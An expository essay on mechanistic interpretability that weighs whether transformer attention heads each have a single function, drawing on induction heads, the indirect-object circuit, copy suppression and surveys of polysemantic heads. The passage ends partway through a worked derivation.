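# Should interpretability assume that each attention head has a single function?

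## Attention heads, circuits and what a head's "function" can mean

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current large language models. At each word in a text, the head selects some earlier words and copies information from them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse engineer trained networks into parts that people can understand, often give individual heads names, such as "induction head", "name mover" or "safety head". They then explain a behaviour by listing the named heads involved and the connections between them, and they call such a set of components and connections a circuit.

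Naming a head after a function suggests that the head has only that function, and it is an open question whether this assumption is sound. One view is that it mostly is. Another is that many heads do several separable jobs, so a label describes only the job someone happened to study. A third is that models spread some computations across many heads, so no single head should be named for them. Neuroscientists have a related debate about mixed selectivity, in which one neuron responds to several variables at once. The answer matters for safety audits, where a claim like "this head produces refusals" may influence a decision about whether to release a model.

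### How a head computes its output

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied closely, each vector has 768 entries and passes through 12 layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons that works on one position at a time. Heads and MLPs read from the vector and add their results to it. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes that token a more probable continuation.

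GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, 144 in all, and each head works in 64 dimensions. At every position the head multiplies the stream vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Explainer*, an interactive guide for non-experts, put the idea simply: the current token's query picks out the earlier tokens with the most similar keys, and the head collects the values found there. Step by step:

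1. The head takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at every position up to and including the current one. It divides each result by 8, the square root of 64. Vaswani and colleagues introduced this scaling in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the original transformer paper, because unscaled dot products worked poorly in high dimensions.
2. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 3, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A head "attends" to a position when it gives that position a large weight.
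3. The head adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.
4. An output matrix expands the sum from 64 numbers back to 768, and the head adds the result to the residual stream.

Write x_i for the stream vector at position i, and W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O for the query, key, value and output matrices. The whole computation is then

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{64}}\right)$$

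*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the four matrices occur here only in two products. The product of W_Q (transposed) and W_K is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The product of W_O and W_V is the OV circuit, which determines what the head reads there and what it writes. Each product is a 768 by 768 matrix, but its rank is at most 64, so a head can write to at most 64 independent directions of the stream. The stream therefore has more than enough dimensions for two heads to write to separate subspaces and never interact.

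Because of this split, the effect of attending to a token depends only on that token and the attention weight, not on why the head attended to it. Two uses of one head can therefore interfere when they attend to the same token. Elhage and colleagues give an example from a one-layer model. Suppose one head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit makes "keep" raise the logits of "mind" and "bay". The head then also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

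### A worked example: the induction head

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models that had attention heads and no MLPs. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, these heads raise the probability of B when A appears again. For example, a typical tokenizer splits "Dursley" into " D", "urs" and "ley". If a passage from *Harry Potter* has already used the name once and has now reached "Mrs. Durs", the right continuation is "ley", and two heads in different layers produce it.

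The earlier head is a previous-token head. Its QK circuit puts most of the attention weight on the previous position. At the first "ley", it reads from "urs", and its OV circuit writes information about "urs" into the residual stream. The stream at that position then encodes "ley" in one subspace and "urs" in another.

The induction head acts at the second "urs". Its query encodes the current token, "urs". Its key matrix reads from the subspace that the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at the first "ley" also encodes "urs". Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the output of one head enters the keys of another. The QK circuit matches the query to this key, which produces a high score and puts most of the attention weight on "ley". The OV circuit then copies the attended token by reading its identity and writing a vector that raises the logit of "ley". If the text contains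 no earlier match, the head attends to the first token and adds almost nothing.

Neither step depends on what A and B are, so the head should also work on random tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses this to define induction heads by their behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that is then repeated. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's probability (copying). The definition doesn't specify how the head does this. The paper reports signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head passes along the position of the previous A and the induction head shifts it forward by one.

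"A B … A leads to B" is a decent summary of what induction heads do, but the two-head story leaves out much of how they do it, even in a small model. In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the story in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer. When they replaced everything the story treats as irrelevant with activations from an unrelated text, 35% of the induction heads' contribution to prediction survived. Tested separately, the account of the values preserved 90%, the account of the keys 79%, and the account of the queries 51%. Richer hypotheses, which let the induction heads draw on the last three tokens and on first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token, recovered 86% to 91%. Elhage and colleagues also found a software bug behind one of their own diagrams. The corrected version shows two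 of their induction heads relying on a further head that attends to several recent tokens.

### How heads get their names

The easiest evidence to get is the attention pattern, the table of weights from each position to every earlier one, but it can mislead. A large weight on a position with a small value vector moves almost no information, as happens when induction heads attend to the first token by default. The pattern also hides dependence on other heads. An induction head's weights show that it attends to "ley", but not that a previous-token head made this possible.

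A second kind of evidence is the head's direct effect on the output. Because every head adds its vector to the stream, a researcher can multiply one head's vector by the matrix that produces the logits and see which tokens it promotes. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named their "name mover" heads partly in this way in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which traces how GPT-2 small decides which of two people in a sentence receives an object. The previous-token head in the induction example would score poorly on this test because it affects the output through another head.

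Ablation means removing a head's output and measuring what changes. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations and found that, in small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning (the improvement in prediction as the model reads more of a text) appeared to come from the induction heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) similarly reports that removing the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores hurts in-context learning much more than removing the same number at random. But ablation scores need careful interpretation, because measured in-context learning went up when Olsson and colleagues removed most of the other heads. They attribute this to some tokens being predictable both from general knowledge of language and from the context, so damaging the model's use of general knowledge leaves more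 for the context to contribute.

The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the head's output. Setting the output to zero is arbitrary, because later layers may rely on its average value as a constant, and Wang and colleagues found that doing so gave noisy results. They instead used the head's average output over a reference set of sentences. Averaging removes information that varies across the set but keeps what stays the same, so the function that an ablation reveals depends partly on which sentences are in the set.

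Activation patching is more specific. The researcher runs the model on two inputs and inserts a head's output from one run into the other. If the answer changes, the head was carrying some of the information that differs between the inputs. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* uses this to separate two types of copying. When a patched head makes only the next copied token more likely, it copies single tokens. When it also makes the token after that more likely, it seems to carry a whole word. Wang and colleagues refined this into path patching, which holds all other heads at their original outputs so that the change can reach a chosen later component only directly or through MLPs.

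Researchers usually apply all these methods to inputs that suit one task. A head that passes every test on those inputs may still behave differently on the full distribution, the whole range of text that a model processes.

### Polysemantic heads and superposition

A head is polysemantic if it carries out several unrelated behaviours on different inputs. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes one in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that links the two tokens of a year such as 1776 in some texts and links one line break to the previous one in others. Whether two behaviours are unrelated is partly a judgement, because both may reflect a single concept that the researcher hasn't thought of.

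A model in superposition stores more features or computations than it has units or dimensions, so they overlap, and later components can tell them apart only by combining units. Limited space pushes models toward superposition. In GPT-2 small, for example, the 144 heads have a total of 9,216 output dimensions but all write into the same 768 dimensions.

People often treat polysemanticity and superposition as the same thing, which does limited harm for neurons. A neuron writes along a single direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers can't distinguish them without input from other neurons. Luger and colleagues count that as superposition by definition. This seems slightly too broad, because two neurons that encode x + y and x − y must also be read together, yet they store no more than two features. Luger and colleagues are still right that a head can be polysemantic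 without any superposition. A head in GPT-2 small can write in up to 64 directions, so it can put years in some of them and line breaks in others, and later layers can read either one from this head alone.

Conversely, several heads could in principle share a computation that can't be seen in any one of them, even though each looks simple on its own. Luger and colleagues suspect that this happens, but as of May 2026 they had no confirmed example from a real language model.

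### Three senses of "single function"

Saying that a head has a single function can mean that it performs one operation, applying the same rule on every input. It can also mean that the head has one task role, a single contribution to a particular task. Or it can mean that the head has an exclusive function, doing the named job and nothing else on any input. Exclusive function is the hardest to establish, because prompts from one task don't show what the head does outside that task. Induction heads show that one of these claims can be true of a head while another is false.

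Two heads in GPT-2 small passed both of Olsson and colleagues' tests when Wang and colleagues tried them on repeated random tokens, where the heads promoted the next token. In the task about who receives an object, later heads used the same two heads' output as a signal of where a repeated name had first occurred. Wang and colleagues checked this by patching the two heads along with a pair that detects duplicate tokens. Altering the position signal had at least 88% of the effect of patching the later heads that receive it, while changing the names but keeping their positions had less than 8%. The two heads performed the same matching operation in both settings, but their role in the task changed. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads produce the position signal, so the OV circuit may do something besides copying.

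A 13-billion-parameter model that Olsson and colleagues examined provides clearer evidence that a head can have more than one function. One of its heads qualifies as an induction head on random tokens but also helps to translate between English, French and German, by attending to the word in the earlier sentence whose translation should come next. Another matches lines of text that follow the same template, with about 65% of its attention on the correct positions. Describing either head as repeating earlier text is accurate but incomplete. *Some common confusion about induction heads* speculates that some heads do complicated work on natural text and fall back on induction when random tokens offer no other pattern to use.

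A single operation might still cover all of this if the rule allows A to match something similar to A. Luger and colleagues found direct support in a head that works on rhyme. At the end of a line of verse, on the word "gleam", the head attends to the line break that followed "dream". Its QK circuit matches the vowel sound, and its OV circuit copies the line break just as a literal induction head would. The translation head fits the rule less well. Its prefix-matching score is 0.85, higher than the 0.75 of a head that copies literally, but its copying score is 0.20, compared with the literal head's 0.89. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers complete the translation. The looser rule, "attend to what followed something similar, then copy it", covers repetition, translation and rhyme, but it also predicts less, because it doesn't specify which kinds of similarity a given head responds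 to.

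## The case for one function per head

The view that each head has one function requires that training makes heads specialise, and that a good label predicts what a head does on inputs that nobody used to choose the label. If both hold, a few dozen named heads and their connections can explain a behaviour briefly enough for a person to read and check. The view can be right even if some current labels are wrong. If a head that repeats random tokens also helps with translation, for example, its label may be wrong, and a better description might explain both behaviours with one rule.

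### Specialised heads in a translation model

Some of the early evidence came from machine translation. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied the 48 heads, eight in each of six layers, in a translation model's encoder, the half that reads the source sentence. They found three kinds among the heads that contributed most to the model's predictions. Positional heads put their largest weight on a neighbouring token at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads linked grammatically related words more often than the usual distance between such words could explain. In an English-Russian model, for instance, the best head for getting from a verb to its object was right 78% of the time, compared with 41% for always guessing the most common distance. The third kind, a single head in the first layer, pointed to the rarest words in the sentence.

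To find out whether the other heads mattered, Voita and colleagues gave every encoder head a gate and trained the model further with a penalty for each open gate. Training closed the gates of the heads that the model could most easily do without. Removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered the model's score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points from 29.6. With only 17 heads left, a model trained on subtitles still had all the functions they had identified.

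This is good evidence that heads specialise, but weaker evidence that each has an exclusive function. Some heads met the criteria for several grammatical relations at once. As pruning went on, positional heads also began to track syntax, so a head's job seems to depend partly on how many other heads are available to share the work. (The encoder was still learning during pruning, so these heads may have acquired the second job only then.)

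*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) offers a theory of how heads specialise. In its simplified model of attention, the heads are unspecialised at the start of training, then align one after another with different signals in the data. The theory also aims to explain why many heads in real models continue to learn much the same thing as other heads.

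### One sentence, 26 heads

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small shows what labels can do for an explanation. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. It prefers the right name in 99.3% of such sentences. A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the one that is left. The heads do something similar:

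1. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Two previous-token heads and four induction heads supply the same information through the usual induction match, which leads from the second "John" to "went".
2. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John". They pass on the name and the position of its first occurrence, and the position has the larger effect.
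3. Three name movers also act at "to". The S-inhibition heads alter their queries so that they attend less to "John". On average they put 59% of their attention on the indirect object, and they raise the logit of the name they attend to.
4. Two negative name movers attend to the same name and lower its logit, though not by enough to change the answer.

The remaining eight heads are backup name movers. Wang and colleagues discovered them by removing all three name movers at once. The model's preference for "Mary" over "John", measured as a difference in logits, fell by only 5% because the backups took over. They bring the total to 26 heads in seven classes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) still lists the heads by class and presents the circuit as one of the best-known examples of circuit analysis.

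The labels also predict when the model will make mistakes. If it works by ruling out repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, but the circuit does explain why only the sentence about Mary raises the error rate.

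When the output of every head outside the circuit was replaced by its average, the remaining heads preserved 87% of the original logit difference. A harder test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. They did for sets of heads chosen at random or by class, but a deliberate search found sets for which the gap was as large as 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit diagram therefore omits something that matters once parts of the circuit are removed. The labels also describe only the heads' roles in this task, since all the sentences come from 15 templates.

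Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a symbolic version of the same task, with six names and no other words. A model with one head could only split its prediction about evenly between the two names in the prompt, whereas a single layer with two heads solved the task perfectly. To a first approximation, one head writes the sum of the two names and the other writes the correct name minus the incorrect one. With c for the correct name and w for the wrong one,

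$$(c + w) + (c - w) = 2c,$$

so the wrong name cancels out. Even here the division of labour isn't perfectly clean, because the second head also writes a little of the sum. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models are more complicated because those models have to serve many tasks at once. That is an awkward explanation for anyone who wants one function per head, since the same pressure could push several functions into a single head.

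### A "negative" head with a general job

Head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero) is one of the two negative name movers. On Wang and colleagues' sentences, its behaviour looks counterproductive because it attends to the correct name and makes the model less likely to predict it. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined what the head does on OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training data.

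In "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict that "love" will come next because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. When the model is about to predict a token that is already in the context, the head attends to that token and suppresses it. In the Mary and John sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the context, so head 10.7 suppresses it even though it is the correct answer. The same operation can therefore help on one text and hurt on another. Copy suppression also explains why head 10.7 opposes induction on repeated random tokens, a behaviour for which Olsson and colleagues had a separate name. No other head in GPT-2 small scored higher on either behaviour.

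Part of the evidence comes from the weights, so it does not depend on the choice of prompts. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the OV circuit would do if the head attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten that the head would suppress most. Most of the exceptions they describe are function words such as "of" and "the".

To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they designed an ablation that removes everything except copy suppression. At each position, it keeps the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model currently rates as most likely to come next. From each of these contributions, it keeps only the part that lowers the logit of the attended token. Averages replace the rest. They then compared the model's predictions before and after using the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability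 distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. As a baseline, they averaged out the head's entire direct effect on the output. Over OpenWebText, this gave

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{copy suppression kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{whole head averaged out}}} = 76.9\%,$$

where each D is an average KL divergence.

The 76.9% figure is a share of the head's effect on predictions, so it doesn't mean that the head performs copy suppression on 76.9% of inputs. It also depends on the measure. Copy suppression accounts for 82% of the head's net effect on the model's loss, but only 45% when increases and decreases in loss both count as positive instead of cancelling out. Zero is also the wrong baseline, because the same kind of ablation preserved more than half the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, although head 10.7 scored highest.

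The ablation is also limited because it uses the head's own attention weights. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the weights using only how strongly the model was predicting each token, they recovered just 25% of the effect. They reached 61% by including related word forms and fitting two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The description therefore captures what the head does when it attends to a token better than how strongly it will attend, a gap the paper acknowledges. Still, it supports the claim that the head has one main operation across ordinary text, which is a much broader claim than a label from a single task can support.

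### When the label is too narrow

A third description covers most of what "negative name mover" and "anti-induction head" describe, although the two labels sounded like separate functions. This suggests a general reply to claims that heads do many things. A task shows only the part of a head's rule that it exercises, so a label based on one task will often be too narrow, and the head will seem to acquire a new function whenever someone tries a new task.

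The rhyming head in Claude Haiku 3.5 fits this reply well, because it differs from a literal induction head only in what its QK circuit matches. Luger and colleagues showed this by breaking the head's inputs and outputs into features, which are directions in the residual stream that a separate trained model identifies and that often correspond to recognisable concepts. The head matches a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound, whereas literal induction would match a specific token.

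Other heads in the same model match words across languages, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another. These behaviours have little in common at the level of tokens, but they are all induction at the level of features, and each head's QK circuit shows which kind of similarity it uses.

The "answer selection" head is a harder case. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues introduced the label in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), where they gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. When the model had to answer, a small group of heads matched a query feature for "about to answer a multiple-choice question" with a "correct answer" feature at the option 1945. They then copied the letter B, which the model had stored there. Suppressing the "correct answer" feature at that option and adding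 it at another changed the model's choice. Kamath and colleagues noted that their labels describe what heads do on the prompt under study, and that they generally expect the same heads to do other things elsewhere.

Luger and colleagues later examined the texts from the full distribution that most activated one of these heads. None of the top examples was a multiple-choice question. The head was also active in a function for classifying sentiment and in a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the OV circuit copied content stored at the attended token, and the QK circuit connected content the model had marked as relevant with a place where it was about to produce such content. They therefore redescribed the head as helping the model repeat earlier material by identifying what the model is about to mention.

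Their best evidence for a single function comes from the key matrix. The features that mark different kinds of relevant content point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head maps them close together, as we would expect if it treats them as the same thing. By contrast, in the head that measures line width among other jobs, the features most closely linked to years are all about years.

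Even so, Luger and colleagues say they aren't fully convinced. The examples have a similar structure, but each activates a different set of features, and the multiple-choice query feature never occurs with the sentiment key feature. The head might have many behaviours that merely share a template. They had examined only a handful of examples and had no description precise enough to check against the rest.

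The original label, "selects the correct answer", may be too narrow even within multiple choice, whether or not the same heads handle every prompt format. *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a LessWrong post, tests Llama 3 models on prompts that put either the question or the options first. If the options come first, the model processes each one before it has seen the question, so no feature at that point can mark an option as correct. The post's author allows that the two formats could rely on the same heads, in which case the tests couldn't separate the two mechanisms.

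### When a broader label stops predicting anything

Anyone can defend the claim that a head has a single function by making the label vaguer. For example, "moves relevant information to where the model uses it" is true of nearly every useful head in every transformer, so it rules out nothing. A broader label supports the one-function view only if it could still turn out to be wrong.

One way to test a description is to score it on both what it covers and what it correctly excludes. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) does this for features in the outputs of GPT-2 small's heads, testing whether a rule can distinguish texts that strongly activate a feature from an equal number that don't activate it at all. A rule that always predicts activity would catch every real case, but only about half of its predictions would be right. Each rule describes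 a single feature, and the paper samples 100 features from each head, so success would not by itself show that one rule describes a whole head.

Copy suppression does well by this standard because it specifies which token the head should attend to and which logit should fall. The heads in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) also have a broad label with a definite limit. They carry the criterion for choosing an item from a list, such as belonging to a category. When researchers moved a query from one prompt into another, the criterion still worked across list formats and languages, but it worked poorly when the question came before the list. The label "repeats content marked as relevant" doesn't yet have such a limit, so the answer-selection head is weaker evidence for the one-function view than head 10.7.

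A control experiment can also lead to a label that is too broad. Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, looked for heads in GPT-2 small that detect whether a token has appeared before. Three such heads respond to repeated tokens of any kind, so "detects repeated names" would be too narrow for them. A fourth candidate, head 3.0, attended about 51 times as strongly from a repeated word to its first occurrence as from an unrepeated word to a random earlier position. But in a control with texts of fixed length, it also attended to earlier text when the current token was new, so Balogh relabelled it a general "prefix-attention" head.

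That conclusion seems too strong. The control counted a false alarm whenever attention to the earlier text exceeded 0.1, and the ordinary heads that Balogh used for comparison exceeded that threshold every time. Both results are compatible with a head that prefers repeated tokens and attends elsewhere when there are none. The label "prefix attention" accounts for the control result but no longer explains why the head prefers repeated tokens.

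Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) ran the most demanding test of labels so far in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They had a language model write Python programs that predict a head's attention pattern from the text alone. They compared the programs' predictions with the real patterns on new text, then ran models with programs in place of the heads' own attention. Replacing up to 30% or 40% of the heads caused no significant loss on question-answering benchmarks. When the programs came from the wrong category, replacing 5% to 10% of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by more than 1,000%.

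The benchmark result is weaker evidence than it seems. Hayes and colleagues first replaced the easiest heads with programs, and many of these heads attend mostly to the first token and contribute little. In GPT-2 small, deleting the same heads gave nearly the same benchmark scores until about half of all heads were gone. The perplexity results are better evidence, because in both GPT-2 small and a three-billion-parameter Llama model, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting them at every level tested.

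The programs are limited as evidence for individual labels in two further ways. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 small, the best-fitting program was written for a different head. Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that some programs are general enough to describe several heads, but it also means that a description generated from a head's own behaviour was rarely the best available. The programs also replace only the attention pattern and leave the original OV circuit in place, so a good fit shows that the code captures where a head attends but doesn't show what the head does with the information there.

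### Heads as units of engineering

Engineers still build on the idea that heads have different jobs. The compute needed for full attention grows with the square of the text's length. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, used interpretability methods to find the heads in a small Qwen model that matter most for retrieving information from a long text. They kept full attention for those heads and gave the others linear attention, which uses less compute and compresses earlier text into a memory of fixed size. With seven linear heads for every full one, the model matched the long-context performance of a design with three linear layers for every full-attention layer. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) similarly stores the keys and values of the entire text only for retrieval heads and lets the other heads discard distant tokens.

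These designs are evidence that heads in the same layer differ in stable and useful ways. But the designs require only that a few heads be important for retrieval, and those heads may have other functions too. A head that keeps full attention can still perform all its functions, including any that no one has identified. Tan and colleagues also trained the model further after the change, so the other heads could adapt to the more efficient mechanism.

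## The case that many heads do several separate jobs

The description of head 10.7 holds up across ordinary text, but researchers have tested few other heads that broadly. When they have, they have often found behaviours that are hard to explain with one rule.

The view that many heads do several separate jobs depends on two claims. The first is that a single head can matter for behaviours with no obvious connection, and the second is that someone could in principle change one of these behaviours without changing the others. There is good evidence for the first claim but much less for the second, mainly because nobody seems to have split a head into parts and shown that they add up to the original.

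### Three behaviours in one small head

Researchers tracing how a model with four layers of attention and no MLPs completes documentation for Python functions noticed that one head, 1.4, attended to the last few tokens in one part of the prompt and acted as an induction head in another. In 2023 they ran the model on 5,000 prompts from its training data, which mixes web text and code. They classified about 5 million rows of the head's attention pattern by behaviour, with one row for each position in the text. A row counted as an example of a behaviour only if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of its attention.

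The head most often attended to recent tokens. The next most common categories were rows where the head was inactive and rows that fitted none of the definitions. On two tokens that combine a line break with indentation, about 87% of rows were unclassified. The researchers believed that most of these followed a pattern they hadn't defined in advance, in which the head attends to an earlier line break with deeper indentation.

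To test whether the behaviours mattered, the researchers wrote prompts for three of them. They then made the head attend only to the start-of-text marker at the one position where the behaviour occurred.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Top prediction correct | Mean probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to deeper indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
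| Attending to recent tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

The same replacement at other positions made little difference, so the model depended on what the head did at that point in the text.

This is solid evidence that one head matters in three situations, but weaker evidence that it has three functions. Matching one indented line break with another resembles the matching step in induction, so a defender of the one-function view could argue that these two behaviours are the same function. Attention to recent tokens is harder to explain by the same rule. The researchers learned little about how the head produces each behaviour, so they couldn't tell whether the behaviours use different parts of its weights. They suggested that the model reuses the head because this saves parameters.

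### A survey of every head in GPT-2 small

Head 1.4 could be an oddity of a small model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of feature directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. Kissane and colleagues trained one for each layer on the outputs of its 12 heads, taken before the output matrix and joined end to end. Every feature direction therefore has 12 slices, one per head, and the length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature. With d_{i,k} for the slice of feature i that belongs to head k, the head's share is

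$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

For each head, they took the ten features with the highest shares, read the texts that activated them and judged whether the features were related. In 14 heads, all ten were closely related. They concluded that the other 130 heads, about 90% of the total, perform at least two different tasks.

This number depends on a strict rule, which counts a head as having several tasks even if only one or two of its ten features are unrelated to the rest. Eight of the 130 heads fit that description, and the survey classed them as plausibly doing one thing "with minor exceptions". Counting them as single-task heads lowers the share with several tasks to 85%. Another four heads had features in exactly two categories. Excluding those as well leaves 118 heads, or 82% of all the heads surveyed.

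Some features also have no clear interpretation, which makes it hard for a head to pass. Kissane and colleagues sampled 30 features per layer and could interpret about 80% of them on average, ranging from 97% to 60% across layers. If each head's ten features were a random draw from its layer, only about 35 of the 144 heads would have ten interpretable ones. Most heads would then presumably fail the test even if every head had a single job. The top ten aren't a random draw, and only 14 heads passed, well below 35, so uninterpretable features can't explain the whole result. But they do make "90%" a poor estimate of how many heads have unrelated jobs.

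The survey also depends on a person's judgment of which features are related. All ten features of head 5.10 respond to the subject of a passage and promote words that suit it. The survey counted this as several tasks because some of the subjects were unrelated, but noted that the head could have one general job of tracking context. The survey may also undercount a head's jobs. Even if the ten main features are all related, features further down the list may do smaller jobs, so the 14 heads are only candidates for having a single function.

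Kissane and colleagues checked one head, 10.2, without using the dictionary. Its features suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and helps complete the random-looking strings at the end of web addresses. The researchers built a set of prompts for each task and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Ablating head 10.2 reduced performance the most on both tasks. The other 129 heads would need a similar check.

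The same survey found that some heads are more specialised than their labels suggest. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, and Kissane and colleagues asked why it has both. On repeated random tokens, head 5.5 put about 0.7 of its attention on the expected token after a single matching token. Head 5.1 put less than 0.3 there until at least two tokens in a row matched, and then more than 0.7. When they replaced the second matching token of a longer match in real text with a random one, head 5.1's attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. Heads can evidently differ in precise ways and still each do more than one thing.

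An apparent second job can turn out to be the same as the first, and the Mary and John task may be an example. Wang and colleagues found that induction heads pass on a position signal in this task, but didn't work out what it was. According to Kissane and colleagues, the signal indicates whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the word "and". They replaced the outputs of the two attention layers that contain induction heads with outputs from prompts that had different names and extra text. The model kept 93% of its preference for the right name as long as the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%. An induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier name, and this token is "and" only if the name came first, so ordinary copying could supply the signal without a second operation.

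### Years, split words and line breaks

The clearest case so far is the head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that links the two tokens of a year. Anthropic researchers already knew it as a "line width" head, one of several that work out how many characters a line contains. Luger and colleagues looked at its behaviour on the full distribution and found three patterns. The head attends from the second token of a year to the first (from "776" to "1" in 1776), from the end of a split word to its beginning (for example, from "ability" to "interpret"), and from one line break to the previous one. Only the last pattern has to do with line width. Together, the three covered most of the examples they browsed.

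A head can still represent different tokens similarly, so the three patterns might be one behaviour. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where the head's output was largest. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a set of activations varies most. The years, split words and line breaks formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs. The answer-selection head, by contrast, produced one continuous cloud.

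Luger and colleagues treat these clusters as a hint. PCA picks out directions with high variance, and some of those may have no effect on where the head attends. It may also miss a distinction that matters but accounts for little of the variance. Digits, word endings and line breaks also already differ in the residual stream, and some of that difference would survive almost any projection, so clusters alone don't show that the head treats the three cases differently. Together, the clusters and the attention patterns make a good but not conclusive case that the head does several jobs.

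Researchers can also separate one of a head's jobs from the others and still describe it incorrectly. When Luger and colleagues broke down the head's attention on individual years, they found a feature for the token "1" paired with a feature for the three digits after it. This suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999, all of which the tokenizer splits in the same way. But when they changed only the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly to years from 1000 to 1986 and not to later ones. They don't explain the cut-off, which neither the attention patterns nor the feature analysis had shown.

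Another head in the same model shows how hard it can be to count a head's jobs. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The geometry of the head's QK circuit explains why. In the residual stream, a country's vector is slightly similar to those of its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. The head's query and key matrices change this to −0.47, so the country's name attends less to its own cities. But on ordinary text, many of the examples that activate this head contain no odd one out, and some have nothing to do with places. The mechanism is real and predicts behaviour on new sentences, but Luger and colleagues couldn't separate it cleanly from whatever else the head does with places.

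### How two jobs fit into one head

A small example shows how a head can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose that its OV matrix is the sum of two rank-one parts, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another:

$$W_O W_V = u_1 v_1^{\top} + u_2 v_2^{\top}, \qquad u_1^{\top} u_2 = 0, \quad \lVert u_1 \rVert = \lVert u_2 \rVert = 1$$

The first part might read information about line breaks along v_1 and write it along u_1, while the second does the same for years along v_2 and u_2. Putting this into the formula for a head's output gives

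$$h_i = a_i u_1 + b_i u_2, \qquad a_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_1^{\top} x_j, \quad b_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_2^{\top} x_j$$

A later component that reads along u_1 receives

$$u_1^{\top} h_i = a_i\, u_1^{\top} u_1 + b_i\, u_1^{\top} u_2 = a_i$$

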